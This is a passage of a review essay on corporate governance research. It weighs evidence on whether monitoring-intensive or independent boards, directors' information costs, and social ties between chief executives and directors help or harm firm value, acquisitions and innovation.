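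The loss in Tobin's q depended on how much advice a firm was likely to need. The draft ranks firms by complexity, using the number of industries and regions they operated in, their research spending and the share of their assets that wasn't physical. At a fairly simple firm (a quarter of the way up the ranking), q was about 0.02 lower with a monitoring-intensive board. At a fairly complex one (three-quarters of the way up), it was about 0.12 lower. Complex firms have a higher q, so the same percentage loss would mean a larger drop, but their q would have to be six times as high to account for the whole difference.

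Poor performance might also lead firms to monitor more. Faleye and colleagues tried to rule this out by using board structure in 1998 to predict firm value in later years. This only partly addresses the problem, because a firm with a low q in 1998 probably still had a low q in 2003. They also isolated the part of monitoring intensity that they could predict from the size of a firm's committees and its share of independent directors in 1998. That works only if neither predictor affects q in any other way or shares a cause with it. Hermalin and Weisbach's bargaining model gives a reason to doubt this, since in it successful chief executives obtain less independent boards. The draft reports a statistical test that found no conflict between the two predictors, but the test could miss a bias that runs in the same direction for both.

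A better test would compare firms that had to put directors on several committees because of the 2003 rules with similar firms that already had enough independent directors to share the work.

### Lack of time, lack of support, or silence?

If the losses are real, there are at least three explanations for them.

The draft's explanation is that directors run out of time. Faleye told Bentley University that directors on several oversight committees "may be stretched too thin". A director who joins another company's board gets another fee and more prestige, so he may find extra hours for it. He gains much less from another committee on his present board, so he will probably take the hours from his other work for that firm. He is more likely to cut back on advice than on monitoring, because monitoring failures expose him to lawsuits. The draft cites a 2007 survey by the recruitment firm Heidrick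 & Struggles, in which 84% of directors said they were spending more time on monitoring and less on strategy, at least to some extent.

In the 2011 paper, the chief executive's willingness to take risks also matters. Research often fails, so he will risk it only if he expects the board to support him when it does. If the board seems mainly interested in catching mistakes, he may prefer routine projects with fairly safe results. This explanation could apply even if he hid nothing from the directors.

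The third possibility, proposed by Adams and Ferreira, is that the chief executive tells strict boards less. Neither version of the study measures what executives disclosed, but the pattern of gains and losses fits their theory. Monitoring-intensive boards did better on share returns, pay and accounts, which directors can learn about from the market, consultants and auditors. They did worse on acquisitions and research, where directors depend most on the chief executive. However, a shortage of time would produce the same pattern, because pay and accounts are the committees' job and an overworked director would neglect whatever lay outside it.

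One result in the draft favours the time explanation. About 37% of the boards had at least one independent director who sat on none of the three committees. Having such a director was associated with a q 0.086 higher, nearly offsetting the 0.097 loss estimated for a monitoring-intensive board in the same regression. If the chief executive kept quiet because the board was strict, one director with spare time shouldn't make much difference, because that director could pass on what he learned to colleagues who might use it against the chief executive. The benefit was clear only for directors who had served for more than a year, as we would expect if it came from advice. But firms with directors to spare may differ in other ways. A chief executive might also confide in one director who has no say over his pay, which is part of the case for separate advisory directors.

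Research on acquisitions abroad also fits the time explanation. Deepak Datta, Dynah Basuil and Ankita Agarwal studied 250 large foreign acquisitions by US manufacturers between 1991 and 2006. The Asian Institute of Management reports that buyers with larger boards and more influential outside directors created more value for shareholders. A larger board has more people to share the work. If influential outside directors silenced chief executives, these buyers should have done worse, unless the directors' own knowledge made up for what they weren't told. Another study, described in the Strategic Management Society's *Want to unlock value from intangible assets abroad?*, found that investors generally welcomed acquisitions by research-heavy firms, but the full benefit depended on an effective board. The researchers judged effectiveness partly by the board's independence and partly by whether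 its directors had time to spare from other boards.

The explanations call for different remedies. The draft suggests adding independent directors, making committees smaller, or spreading the seats more evenly, all of which would give directors more time to advise. None of these changes would reassure a chief executive who kept quiet because he feared losing control, and directors with more time might monitor him more closely. On the present evidence, lack of time is the most likely of the three explanations. The study therefore gives only weak support to the claim that strict boards are told less, although many people would read it as evidence for that claim.

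### Smaller losses and smaller gains

A lower average return could mean that strict boards let through more bad acquisitions, or that they miss more good ones. *Is There a ‘Dark Side’ to Monitoring?* (Goranova, Priem and colleagues, 2017) measures the size of gains and losses in 1,451 acquisitions by US firms from 1997 to 2006. It multiplies each buyer's announcement return by its market value and ignores the sign, so a $10 billion firm has a swing of $300 million whether its shares rise or fall 3%.

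Goranova and colleagues measured board monitoring with an index that combined features such as the board's independence, its size and whether the chief executive also chaired it. An increase of one standard deviation in the index was associated with a gain or loss from a deal that was $158.6 million, or about 15%, smaller. Each extra percentage point of shares held by the five largest institutional investors was associated with a gain or loss about $22 million smaller. When the researchers separated the deals that lost money from those that made money, monitoring was associated with both smaller losses and smaller gains.

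Shareholders have less obvious reason to mind than the title suggests. An investor who owns shares in hundreds of firms cares mainly about the average deal, so a board that prevents one $300 million loss and one $300 million gain makes him no better or worse off. If monitoring shrank every gain and loss by 15%, and the average outcome was a loss, he would be slightly better off. Such a change would not produce the lower average returns that Faleye and colleagues found. Both studies could still be right, because one measures how committee work is divided and the other measures features such as independence.

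Goranova and colleagues suggest that chief executives see close monitoring as distrust, become defensive, and stop discussing problems or asking for advice. Adams and Ferreira make a similar argument, but theirs rests on executives' concern about losing control rather than on hurt feelings. Goranova and colleagues cite a 2006 experiment by Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld, in which control improved the worst performances but made willing participants do less. Participants could reduce their effort without giving up a major deal, as a chief executive might have to, so it is hard to know how far the result applies to chief executives.

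Smaller share-price swings also don't prove that executives chose different deals. Armstrong and colleagues found that when firms had to add independent directors, they became more open with investors. Better-informed investors will be less surprised by a firm's announcements, so its share price will move less in both directions even if its acquisitions are the same.

The sample also includes only announced deals, so it omits bids that directors rejected in private or that the chief executive never dared to propose. Such cases would be hard to classify anyway, as the mixed verdicts on Coca-Cola's refusal to buy Quaker show.

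Goranova and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of monitoring by predicting each firm's governance from that of another firm in the same sector and metropolitan area. They reasoned that firms copy their neighbours' boards, but that a neighbour's board can't affect how a firm's own acquisitions turn out. However, neighbours in the same sector also share booms and slumps. If software firms in one city all had lax boards and volatile share prices during a local boom, researchers using this method could attribute the volatility to the boards when the boom caused it.

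### More patents, but in familiar fields

On innovation, there is evidence that depends less on firms' own choices. Balsmeier, Fleming and Manso (2017), in *Independent boards and innovation*, used regulatory changes to study firms that moved to independent boards. These firms obtained more patents, made more claims in them, and received more citations from later patents in total. (Citations are a rough measure of how useful other inventors found the work.)

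The extra citations came mainly from patents in the middle of the citation range. Riskier research should produce more uncited patents and more very highly cited ones, but neither number changed significantly. The firms also focused more on crowded areas of technology that they already knew. Their boards seem to have encouraged more familiar work, perhaps because outsiders can count patents without understanding the technology.

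The move towards familiar fields fits Faleye and colleagues' suggestion that closely watched executives prefer safe projects, but the increase in patents and total citations doesn't fit a general decline in innovation. Balsmeier and colleagues have stronger evidence on the effect of independence itself, because regulation prompted the changes they studied. But they didn't test what happens when a few independent directors have to fill all the committees, and a firm could add independent directors without overloading any of them.

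Balsmeier and colleagues found no clear evidence that independent boards reduce the number of breakthroughs, measured by highly cited patents. Such patents are rare, though, so a modest fall would be easy to miss. If their number stayed the same while the total grew, they made up a smaller share of the firms' patents.

Later work on research spending suggests the opposite of the 2011 paper. Ahmad and Kowalewski (2021) found that firms in 40 countries spent more on research after governance reforms. Reforms that required independent boards or independent audit committees had the largest effects, especially in high technology and health. An audit committee is one of the three monitoring committees, so more monitoring doesn't always reduce research. But higher spending doesn't necessarily mean bolder research. The firms in Balsmeier and colleagues' study produced more patents without becoming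 clearly more adventurous.

*Too much of a good thing* (2016) argues that research spending first rises with board monitoring and then falls, and that the turning point depends on the skills of the people in the firm and its industry. This could reconcile the two sets of results if reforms helped firms whose boards had barely monitored, while extra committee work hurt firms whose boards were already strict. But a curve that rises and then falls can fit almost any two conflicting findings, so it explains little until someone shows where the peak lies and that the firms in each study were on the expected side of it.

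Formal independence may also matter less than how a director came to join the board. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* studies "co-opted" directors, who joined after the chief executive took office and may feel some loyalty to him. At a typical firm, each additional co-opted director was associated with 0.19 more patents a year, and directors who were also formally independent accounted for most of that association. Feng and colleagues, who treated boards with many co-opted directors as weak monitors, also found more valuable patents at firms with such boards. So the increase in patents under independent boards doesn't necessarily come from stricter monitoring, since some of the new directors may have met the stock exchange's tests of independence but still owed their seats to the chief executive. However, long-serving chief executives have usually done well, so a firm's success could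 explain both its patents and its co-opted directors.

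## When do outside directors improve a firm's performance?

If outside directors can only be as useful as their information, adding more of them should help firms that outsiders understand easily and may hurt firms that they don't. A study that averaged the two kinds of firm together would find little effect, as most studies have. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010) tested this idea in *When are outside directors effective?*, using rules that forced some US firms to add outside directors. Performance improved at firms where information was easy for outsiders to get and worsened where it was hard to get.

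### Measuring information cost

A firm's *information cost* is how hard it is for an outsider to learn what he needs to know about it. Nobody can observe this directly, so Duchin and colleagues looked at stock analysts, who are also outsiders and whose forecasts of earnings are on record. They used three measures:

- the number of analysts who forecast the firm's earnings, since more analysts usually means that more information is available;
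- how much the analysts' forecasts differ from one another;
- how far the average forecast is from the earnings that the firm then reports.

Suppose two firms of the same size each earn $1.00 a share. Twenty analysts follow the first, and their forecasts range from $0.97 to $1.02. Three analysts follow the second, and they forecast $0.70, $1.20 and $1.40. The second firm has a higher information cost on all three measures. Duchin and colleagues ranked firms on each measure and averaged the ranks into a single index.

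### Using the reforms as an experiment

A July 2007 draft by Duchin and colleagues addresses the problem that firms choose their own boards. In 2000, 36% of the firms in their sample lacked the fully independent audit committee that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act would soon require. Over the next five years, the share of outside directors rose by 11.3 percentage points more at these firms than at firms that already complied. Duchin and colleagues treated this extra rise as the result of the rules and asked whether performance changed with it.

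Suppose Tobin's q had risen by 5% at the non-compliant firms and not at all at the others. The extra 11.3 percentage points of outside directors would then account for a 5% rise, so ten points would account for about 4.4%. This reasoning works only if failing the rule in 2000 affected later performance solely through the share of outside directors.

They then allowed the effect to vary with information cost, C:

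change in performance = β × D + γ × D × C + other factors

Here D is the change in the share of outside directors predicted from a firm's compliance in 2000 and a few other characteristics. The effect of adding outsiders is β + γC, so if γ is negative, the effect gets worse as information becomes harder to obtain. In the draft, C runs from 1 to 3. The effect turns from a gain into a loss when C is about 1.85 for return on assets (a firm's yearly operating profit as a percentage of its assets), 1.76 for Tobin's q and 2.12 for stock returns. All three points are near the middle of the range, so the gains and losses roughly cancel across all firms.

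### How large are the gains and losses?

Tung (2011), in *The Puzzle of Independent Directors*, gives the published estimates for an increase of ten percentage points in the share of outside directors:

| Measure | Quarter of firms with the lowest information cost | Quarter with the highest |
|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | 1.3 points higher | 1.7 points lower |
| Tobin's q | 8.1% higher | 15.8% lower |
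| Annual stock return | 3.8 points higher | 2.4 points lower |

(Tung's text calls the stock returns annual, but one of his footnotes calls them monthly averages. An extra 3.8% a month would compound to 56% a year, so "annual" is much more likely.)

These effects are large. The average firm in the draft's sample earned 12.6% on its assets. Increasing the share of outside directors by ten percentage points would raise that return to 13.9% at a firm that outsiders understand easily, but reduce it to 10.9% at one that they don't.

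Some of the draft's estimates are too large to believe. When Duchin and colleagues tested whether outsiders held a majority of seats, rather than what share they held, they estimated that switching from an insider to an outsider majority would cut q by about 73% at firms with high information costs. (The draft gives this as a fall of 131% because it measures q in logarithms.) Few things short of fraud do that much damage, and a change in the board's majority is unlikely to.

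The method partly explains the size of this estimate. Failing the audit committee rule raised the chance of a switch in control by only about 25 percentage points, so the calculation multiplies any difference in performance between the two groups of firms by four, including any part that had another cause. The published estimates for the share of outside directors are about half the size of the draft's, but they come from the same kind of calculation.

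Comparing firms without using the reforms gave much smaller effects in the same direction. At firms with low information costs, a ten-percentage-point higher share of outside directors was associated with a return on assets 0.5 percentage points higher, compared with 2.9 in the draft's main estimate. Duchin and colleagues think the ordinary comparison misses most of the effect because firms choose their boards. The main estimate may also exaggerate the effect.

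### Were the two groups of firms comparable?

Many firms had been adding independent directors before they were required to. Kay and Vojtech (2015), in *Corporate governance responses to director rule changes*, point out that firms without independent boards had in effect chosen not to have them, so they probably differed in other ways. In Duchin and colleagues' sample, the non-compliant firms were about as profitable as the compliant ones in 2000 but larger, with an average market value of $13.4 billion compared with $8.4 billion.

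Atanasov and Black (2021), in *The Trouble with Instruments*, re-examined the study and found a more serious problem. They compared non-compliant firms only with compliant firms that had similar characteristics. After this change, failing the rule no longer clearly predicted a larger rise in outside directors. Without that link, the method can't say anything about what outside directors do. Part of the reason may be that a stricter comparison leaves fewer firms to study, which makes any link harder to detect. But Atanasov and Black also found that the two groups were already on different paths before the reforms, and they found similar problems in other papers that use the same rules. (Duchin and colleagues posted comments on an earlier version of this critique in 2015.)

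Another weakness of the equation in the 2007 draft is that it includes information cost only in combination with the change in outside directors. This amounts to assuming that, without that change, firms that are hard to understand would have done as well from 2000 to 2005 as firms that are easy to understand. But the technology boom ended in 2000, and firms with uncertain prospects may have suffered more than others regardless of who sat on their boards. Since compliant firms added some outside directors too, the equation could wrongly attribute the slump to those directors. Among non-compliant firms, q rose by 8% in the group with the lowest information costs and fell by 23% in the group with the highest. To know how much of that gap the new directors caused, we would need to compare it with the gap among firms that already complied.

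The choice of rule also matters because a firm could satisfy the audit committee rule by moving one director to a different committee, without changing the board's membership. If a stricter audit committee then improved or harmed the firm's performance, the method would wrongly attribute the effect to new outside directors on the board. Duchin and colleagues repeated the analysis using the requirement that a majority of the board be independent, and found the same pattern, but weaker.

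Other things changed at the same time. Linck, Netter and Yang, in *The Effects and Unintended Consequences of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, studied eight thousand public companies and found that directors' workload and risk increased. If this happened equally everywhere, it would not distort a comparison between firms. Three other changes are harder to dismiss:

- The firms most affected by the rules on directors also cut the share of pay that they gave in stock by 30–60%, according to Kay and Vojtech, so their chief executives may have had less reason to raise the share price.
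- Chief executives became more closely connected to their top managers, by appointing them or through existing social ties, as Kim and Lu (2016), in *Are Executive Suite Independence and Board Independence Interrelated?*, found. At firms with high information costs, closer connections went with better operating performance, so without them the losses in the table might have been larger.
- Boards gave more of their work to committees made up entirely of independent directors. Adams, Ragunathan and Tumarkin (2016), in *Death by Committee?*, found evidence that this may have hindered communication between inside and independent directors. Average q fell by 4.1% after the reforms.

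Removing inside directors from committee discussions could produce losses at opaque firms even if no executive wanted to hide anything, because those directors could no longer explain the problems being discussed.

### Firms that could keep their directors

A newer study, *Revisiting board independence mandates* (Bowen and Taillard, 2025), looks only at firms that needed more independent directors to reach a majority, instead of comparing firms that complied with firms that didn't. Some of these firms had to replace directors, while others could reclassify existing directors as independent because enough time had passed since they worked for the firm. For example, a former finance chief who retired in 2000 could count as independent by 2004, but one who retired in 2003 could not. These departure dates were mostly settled before anyone knew about the rule, so they should have little to do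 with how well a firm was about to perform.

Return on assets fell by 2.7 percentage points at firms that had to replace directors, relative to firms that could reclassify them. For a firm with $10 billion of assets, that is $270 million a year. Bowen and Taillard found that the two groups had followed parallel paths before the rules, whereas Duchin and colleagues' firms had not. The firms that replaced directors had higher overheads and lower labour productivity afterwards. They kept fewer former employees on the board, and the new directors were more likely to join monitoring committees.

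This is better evidence that forced independence can hurt a firm than the 2010 study was. It doesn't contradict the finding of no average effect, because Bowen and Taillard measured the harm from losing a director who knew the firm, and a firm can add an outsider without losing anyone.

It is less clear that the chief executives of these firms became more secretive. Adams and Ferreira's model is about large, unusual decisions, such as acquisitions, but overheads and labour productivity depend mostly on how a firm runs from day to day. A retired operations manager could help improve both from his own knowledge, even if the chief executive told the board nothing. An earlier version of the research, described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* (2017), fits the model somewhat better. The share of investment going to research and acquisitions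 was 28.3% higher at firms that could keep their directors. Closer monitoring at the other firms could explain this, but so could new directors there who found research projects hard to judge.

Evidence from other countries is more favourable to independence. *Global board reforms and corporate acquisition performance* (2024) reports that firms' acquisitions improved after reforms made their boards more independent. The improvement was largest at big firms with spare cash and in countries that had protected investors poorly. Managers there have the most opportunity to waste shareholders' money, so stricter monitoring can help more. The study sorted firms by how much they needed monitoring, so it doesn't show whether outsiders did worse at firms they found hard to understand.

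### Dependence on the chief executive, or complexity?

Analysts may disagree about a firm for reasons unrelated to what its chief executive knows. If a small drug company is waiting for the result of its only clinical trial, analysts' forecasts will vary widely, but the chief executive doesn't know the result either. Duchin and colleagues wanted their index to measure how much more insiders know than outsiders, but it also picks up uncertainty that both groups share.

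Tung also objects that firms influence their own scores by deciding how much guidance to give analysts, and that directors have far better access to a firm than analysts do. The first objection may matter little in practice. Armstrong and colleagues found that firms became more open after the same rules, but fewer than 2% of the firms in the 2007 draft moved between the low-cost and high-cost groups from 2000 to 2005. The second objection is harder to answer. Coca-Cola's ordinary earnings were probably easy to forecast in 2000, so the index would give it a low information cost, but its directors would still have needed management to tell them what foreign bottlers thought of Gatorade.

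The index does not seem to simply identify complex firms. In a 2008 paper, Jeffrey Coles, Naveen Daniel and Lalitha Naveen argued that complex firms, such as large or diversified ones, need more advice. They found that q rose with board size at complex firms and fell with it at simple ones. The number of outside directors accounted for the relationship at complex firms. If Duchin and colleagues' index mainly measured complexity, outside directors should therefore have helped the firms with high scores, but they seem to have harmed them.

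Coles and colleagues also found some evidence that q rose with the share of insiders at firms that spent heavily on research, where insiders' knowledge is especially valuable. This is closer to what happened at the firms with high information costs. The comparison is only suggestive, because the firms in their 2008 study chose their own boards, and a successful diversified firm may attract more outside directors even if they didn't cause its success.

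Firms seem to take information costs into account when they choose directors, but only slightly. Tung reports that the share of independent directors was only 2.7% lower at the quarter of firms with the highest costs than at the quarter with the lowest. This difference doesn't show that firms choose boards in shareholders' interests. In the 2007 draft's model, even a chief executive who packs the board with insiders to protect himself appoints fewer of them when outsiders are well informed, because he also cares about the firm's value.

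Ferreira, Ferreira and Raposo (2011), in *Board structure and price informativeness*, found that firms whose share prices revealed more about them had less independent boards. This seems to contradict the idea that such firms should have more outside directors because outsiders can judge them more easily.

Their explanation is that the stock market can do some of the board's monitoring. In their model, the share price reveals a poor chief executive with probability p. If the board doesn't then replace him, a buyer takes over the firm and does so with probability r. When the price reveals nothing, the directors find out for themselves with probability d. The best level of independence is

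[p(1 − r) + (1 − p)d] / 4k

where k is the cost of making the board more independent. Suppose k is 0.25 and both r and d are 0.6. As p rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the best level of independence falls from 0.56 to 0.44, because buyers would remove most poor chief executives anyway. If takeovers are rare, with r at 0.1, it rises from 0.66 to 0.84, because the directors have to act on what the price tells them.

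As this predicts, the negative link was stronger at firms with few takeover defences. Boards of firms with informative prices also met less often, and more of their directors had poor attendance.

The result could also mean that the firms with less independent boards were more opaque, which would agree with Duchin and colleagues. Ferreira and colleagues mainly measured how informative prices were by how much trading seemed to come from investors with private information. Such trading moves information into the price, but it also means that some people know things that others don't, and Armstrong and colleagues treated a related measure as a sign of secrecy. However, this reading would not easily explain why the link was stronger at firms with few takeover defences, and the result also held when Ferreira and colleagues used firm-specific share-price movements as their measure.

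### Do outsiders fail because executives hide things?

The results fit the friendly-board argument. In Adams and Ferreira's model, shareholders do best with a strict board if directors can usually learn the facts without the chief executive, and may do better with a friendly board if they can't. Firms with low information costs resemble the first case, and firms with high information costs resemble the second.

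But the same pattern would appear if executives hid nothing. The model in Duchin and colleagues' draft leaves out disclosure and assumes that as information becomes more costly, a firm loses more value under outsiders' control than under insiders'. A chief executive could give his directors every report on a new way of making computer chips, and they might still reject a good project because they couldn't follow the engineering.

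Another of Duchin and colleagues' results seems to count against the friendly-board argument, which depends on directors having useful advice to give. According to Tung, they found no significant effect on performance from directors' financial expertise, academic posts, or work as executives or consultants elsewhere. Tung takes this as a sign that monitoring matters more than advice. However, these are general qualifications, and a finance professor may know nothing about the bottlers or engineers on whom a particular decision depends.

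If the gains at firms with low information costs are real, they also count against Adams and Ferreira's assumption that shareholders choose the board, because shareholders who could choose would already have appointed those outside directors. Hermalin and Weisbach's bargaining model fits these firms better.

Researchers could test whether executives withhold information by comparing firms that are equally hard for outsiders to understand but whose chief executives have different reasons to keep quiet. If executives are withholding information, outside directors should do the most harm where the chief executive values control highly or has little severance pay to protect him. If the problem is only that the business is hard to understand, his severance pay should make no difference.

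## Do social ties between chief executives and directors help or harm?

A chief executive may have less reason to keep quiet if some of the directors are his friends. The numerical tests in the 2003 rules ignore friendship, so two boards with the same share of independent directors can differ a lot in how friendly they are to him. Several researchers have used these differences to study whether friendly boards serve shareholders better. On average, social ties seem to make boards more lenient and acquisitions worse. They may help firms that need a lot of advice, but it is much less clear that they do so by making chief executives more open.

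### How researchers identify a tie

The most direct way to identify social ties is to ask people who their friends are, as Adams did in Sweden. Most researchers compare biographies instead. Hwang and Kim (2009), in *It pays to have friends*, counted a director as tied to the chief executive if the two had at least two things in common, such as their university (if they were also close in age), military service, home region, academic subject or industry. By the usual definition, 87% of the boards they studied were independent, but the figure fell to 62% when they took social ties into account.

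Fracassi and Tate (2012), in *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance*, looked for directors and chief executives who could have met by serving together at another company, working for the same firm in the past, attending the same school at the same time, or being active in the same club or charity.

Both methods will count some strangers as friends and miss some real friendships, as Adams's survey showed for shared universities. Such errors usually make a real effect look smaller than it is. A shared background can also matter for reasons other than friendship, which is a harder problem. For example, two people who spent their careers in chemicals will understand each other's reports even if they dislike each other.

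### More advice and more patents

Westphal's *Collaboration in the boardroom* (1999) showed that social ties can lead chief executives and outside directors to exchange advice more often, which can improve the firm's performance. This challenged researchers' usual assumption that boards work better when they are independent of management. Adams's survey also suggests that such ties can help. But a chief executive who often rings a friend on the board still decides what they talk about, so frequent advice is only weak evidence of candour.

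*Friendly Boards and Innovation* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2017) compared firms' patents and citations using data from 1990 to 2004. It defined a board as friendly if the chief executive had an educational or non-business tie to at least one outside director. Firms with one such director had 7.5% more patents than firms with none, and those patents received 10.4% more citations. The average firm without a tie had 6.3 patents, so the 7.5% difference was about half a patent. Firms with several tied directors had 11.7% more patents than firms with none, and those patents received 14.4% more citations.

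An innovative firm might simply appoint directors who share its chief executive's enthusiasms. If so, the link should come mainly from newly appointed friends, but Kang and colleagues found it for long-serving ones too. They also predicted each firm's ties from those at nearby firms in other, less innovative industries, and got similar results. (This is less conclusive, because a city where executives all know one another may also be one where ideas spread quickly.)

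Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of better advice from that of weaker monitoring, which might encourage a chief executive to take more risks. They favour advice as the explanation because the extra patents appeared even after they controlled for research spending, and because tied directors sat more often on advisory committees than on monitoring ones. Neither reason is very strong. A chief executive who doesn't fear failure may choose bolder projects without spending more, and a firm may keep the chief executive's friends off the audit committee because their presence would look bad.

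In the study, ties from a previous workplace made no difference. If tied directors helped only because they understood the business, former colleagues should have helped the most. This suggests that friendship itself matters, although it could work either by making chief executives more candid or by making directors more lenient.

### Higher pay and worse acquisitions

The evidence that ties make boards more lenient is stronger. In Hwang and Kim's sample of very large US companies, chief executives earned $12.8 million a year on average. They earned about $3.3 million less when a majority of the board was socially as well as financially independent of them. Under such boards, their pay and their chances of keeping their jobs also depended more on the firm's performance.

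Li, Unlu and Wu (2021), in *Are social connections of independent directors all the same?*, found a similar pattern when they separated directors by whom they knew. Firms with more directors tied only to the chief executive paid him more, were less likely to dismiss him and performed worse. Directors tied only to one another had no significant effect on monitoring. The problem therefore seems to be loyalty to the chief executive rather than social ties among directors.

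Fracassi and Tate studied S&P 1500 companies from 2000 to 2007 and found that firms with powerful chief executives were more likely to appoint directors with ties to those executives. They measured power by how many legal provisions protected managers from shareholders, how long the chief executive had served, and how many top titles he held. The share of tied directors did not clearly change after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, even though boards became more independent on paper.

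Like most researchers before them, Fracassi and Tate first found no significant relationship between board independence and firm value. When they reclassified directors with social ties to the chief executive as insiders, board independence was associated with higher firm value. To get closer to cause and effect, they looked at firms that lost a director through death or retirement. Firm value rose when the departing director had ties to the chief executive, and by significantly more than when an untied director left.

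Directors' deaths make a good test because their timing isn't chosen to suit the firm. Retirements are harder to interpret, since a chief executive's friend may choose to leave when the chief executive is losing influence, and investors may welcome that loss of influence more than the director's departure.

Firms with many tied directors also bought other companies more often. Their bids cost their shareholders $473 million on average, $354 million more than bids by other firms. Large firms lose more dollars for any given percentage fall, but the percentage returns at announcement were lower too. The losses were concentrated at firms where shareholders had weak rights.

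All this counts against the friends that chief executives actually have on their boards, but less clearly against Adams and Ferreira's theory. A powerful chief executive who picks his own directors would want a much friendlier board than the model's shareholders would choose. Removing one of his friends could then raise the firm's value even if some friendliness is useful.

### When advice matters more than monitoring

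If the theory is right, ties should help some firms and hurt others. Schmidt (2009), in *Costs and benefits of "friendly" boards during mergers and acquisitions*, tested this on 7,154 mergers between 1994 and 2006. He counted a chief executive and a director as tied if they belonged to the same club, charity, museum board or similar body, or had taken an MBA at the same school within a year of each other.

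He then scored each buyer on two scales. The first measured how much its chief executive needed monitoring, and was higher if the firm had plenty of spare cash, paid him little in shares or had few outside investors watching him. The second measured how useful the board's advice was likely to be, and was higher if the firm was complex, the chief executive was inexperienced or the directors were experts.

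| Buyers | Effect of social ties on the announcement return |
|---|---|
| Above-median need for monitoring | 1.38 percentage points lower |
| Above-median need for advice | 1.91 points higher |
| Above-median need for advice and less need for monitoring | 2.06 or 2.19 points higher, depending on the measure |

These effects are large compared with the average return of 0.61% across all the deals. They largely cancel out in the full sample, where buyers with ties earned 0.15% and those without earned 0.81%, before any adjustment for other differences. Schmidt (2015), the journal version of the thesis, reports the same pattern of gains and losses.

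Ties were also common in the most extreme deals. Between 1998 and 2001, 87 acquisitions cost the buyers' shareholders a total of $397 billion. The chief executive had a tie to the board in 64% of these, compared with 31% of all deals in those years. But he also had one in about 58% of the deals that gained shareholders more than $1 billion. Part of the reason must be that only big companies can gain or lose so much, and their directors sit on many museum boards. Schmidt still found a strong link after controlling for other features of the firms. Ties made an extreme loss more than four times as likely among buyers with a high need for monitoring, and an extreme gain more than three times as likely among those with a high need for advice. This is roughly the opposite of Goranova and colleagues' finding that close monitoring shrinks both losses and gains.

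Schmidt's results are the best evidence that friendly boards can benefit shareholders, because the theory predicts both the gains and the losses. They are weaker evidence about disclosure, because a director who belongs to the right clubs probably knows many bankers, lawyers and possible sellers, and could give better advice on a merger even if the chief executive told him nothing unusual. Schmidt tried to address this by using only the part of social ties that other characteristics of the firm and its board could not explain, and his results became stronger. A useful test would compare these directors with others who are just as well connected, but to different chief executives.

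### Borrowing costs and share-price crashes

Lenders appear to charge companies with friendly boards less interest. In *Friendly Boards and the Cost of Debt*, Seo, Yi and McCumber (2024) studied US companies' bonds from 2000 to 2019, counting a board as friendly if the chief executive had a social tie to at least one outside director. Firms with friendly boards paid on average 2.15 percentage points more interest than the government paid on bonds of similar length, while other firms paid 3.27 points more. Most of this gap arose because firms with friendly boards were larger and more profitable and had less debt. After controlling for such differences, the researchers estimated that a friendly board lowered the interest rate by about 0.32 points, or $3.2 million a year on $1 billion of bonds.

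Seo and colleagues also predicted each firm's board from what was typical in its industry, and the estimate barely changed. But industries where friendly boards are common may also be safer to lend to. Even if the effect is real, it may not help shareholders. Lenders want to be repaid and gain little from a successful gamble, so they may welcome directors who let a cautious chief executive stay cautious.

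We can learn more about bad news from sudden falls in share prices, because problems that executives have hidden often come out all at once. Researchers therefore measure *crash risk*, the extent to which a share's largest daily movements tend to be falls rather than rises.

Two papers from 2025 disagree about whether friendly boards make this better or worse. *The Effect of Friendly Boards on Asset Prices* (2025) reports that firms with friendly boards have a higher crash risk, and suggests that groupthink is the cause. That would be a different problem from secrecy or leniency, because directors who think like the chief executive could hear everything he knows and still fail to see what is wrong.

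Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Similarity Breeds Trust*, found the opposite for boards that shared the chief executive's politics. They scored each person's political donations from −1 (all to Democrats) to 1 (all to Republicans). A firm's similarity score is 1 minus half the distance between the chief executive's score and the independent directors' average. If the chief executive scores 0.5 and the directors average −0.1, the firm's score is 0.7. In about 26,000 firm-years from 2000 to 2019, firms with higher similarity had lower crash risk. The effect was small, as a typical difference in similarity reduced crash risk by about 2.5% of the typical difference in crash risk.

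Their explanation combines a lenient board with strict shareholders. Suppose a chief executive learns that a company he bought is failing, and that there is a 60% chance of a large loss if the firm keeps it. With invented numbers, his choices look like this:

| Board | Shareholders | Chance he loses his job if he tells the board | Chance if he hides it | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Strong | 100% | 60% | Hides it |
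| Friendly | Strong | 0% | 60% | Tells the board |
| Friendly | Weak | 0% | 0% | Hides it, because telling gains him nothing |

Here the chief executive talks to the board because he needs its approval to sell the failing company before shareholders find out how badly it is doing, whereas in Adams and Ferreira's model he talks because he wants advice.

The results fit this account fairly well. Political similarity was clearly associated with lower crash risk only at firms with many institutional investors or few provisions protecting managers. At firms with weaker shareholders, similar politics made the chief executive less likely to lose his job after poor returns. But the estimated effect on crash risk was also negative at firms with few institutional investors, though too imprecise to rule out chance, so the contrast is less sharp than it sounds.

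Dasgupta and colleagues tried to show that similarity was the cause by using Sinclair Broadcast Group's purchases of local television stations. Sinclair's news leans conservative, and after the company bought a station, local directors' donations shifted towards Republicans while chief executives' did not. But the shift was only 0.023 on a scale two points wide. It could change a firm's similarity score by little more than 0.01, compared with a standard deviation of 0.21. Much of the variation in the predicted similarity scores therefore probably came from how partisan the chief executives were, and partisan chief executives may differ from moderate ones in many other ways.

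### Do friends hear more, or only forgive more?

A useful test of whether social ties help or harm has to measure what the directors know or how quickly they act on bad news. Higher pay and fewer dismissals aren't enough to tell, because in Adams and Ferreira's model the chief executive speaks up because the board has become more lenient. We should therefore see leniency whether or not shareholders get any information in return.

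Dasgupta and colleagues ran three such tests. Firms whose directors shared the chief executive's politics were more likely to sell badly received acquisitions within three years, and they wrote down doubtful assets more readily. If friends merely forgave mistakes, these firms should have been slower to correct them. But the researchers identified bad acquisitions by the fall in the buyer's share price on announcement, and doubtful assets by the firm's low market value. Directors could see both without the chief executive's help, so a friendly board may only have made it less embarrassing for him to admit what others already suspected.

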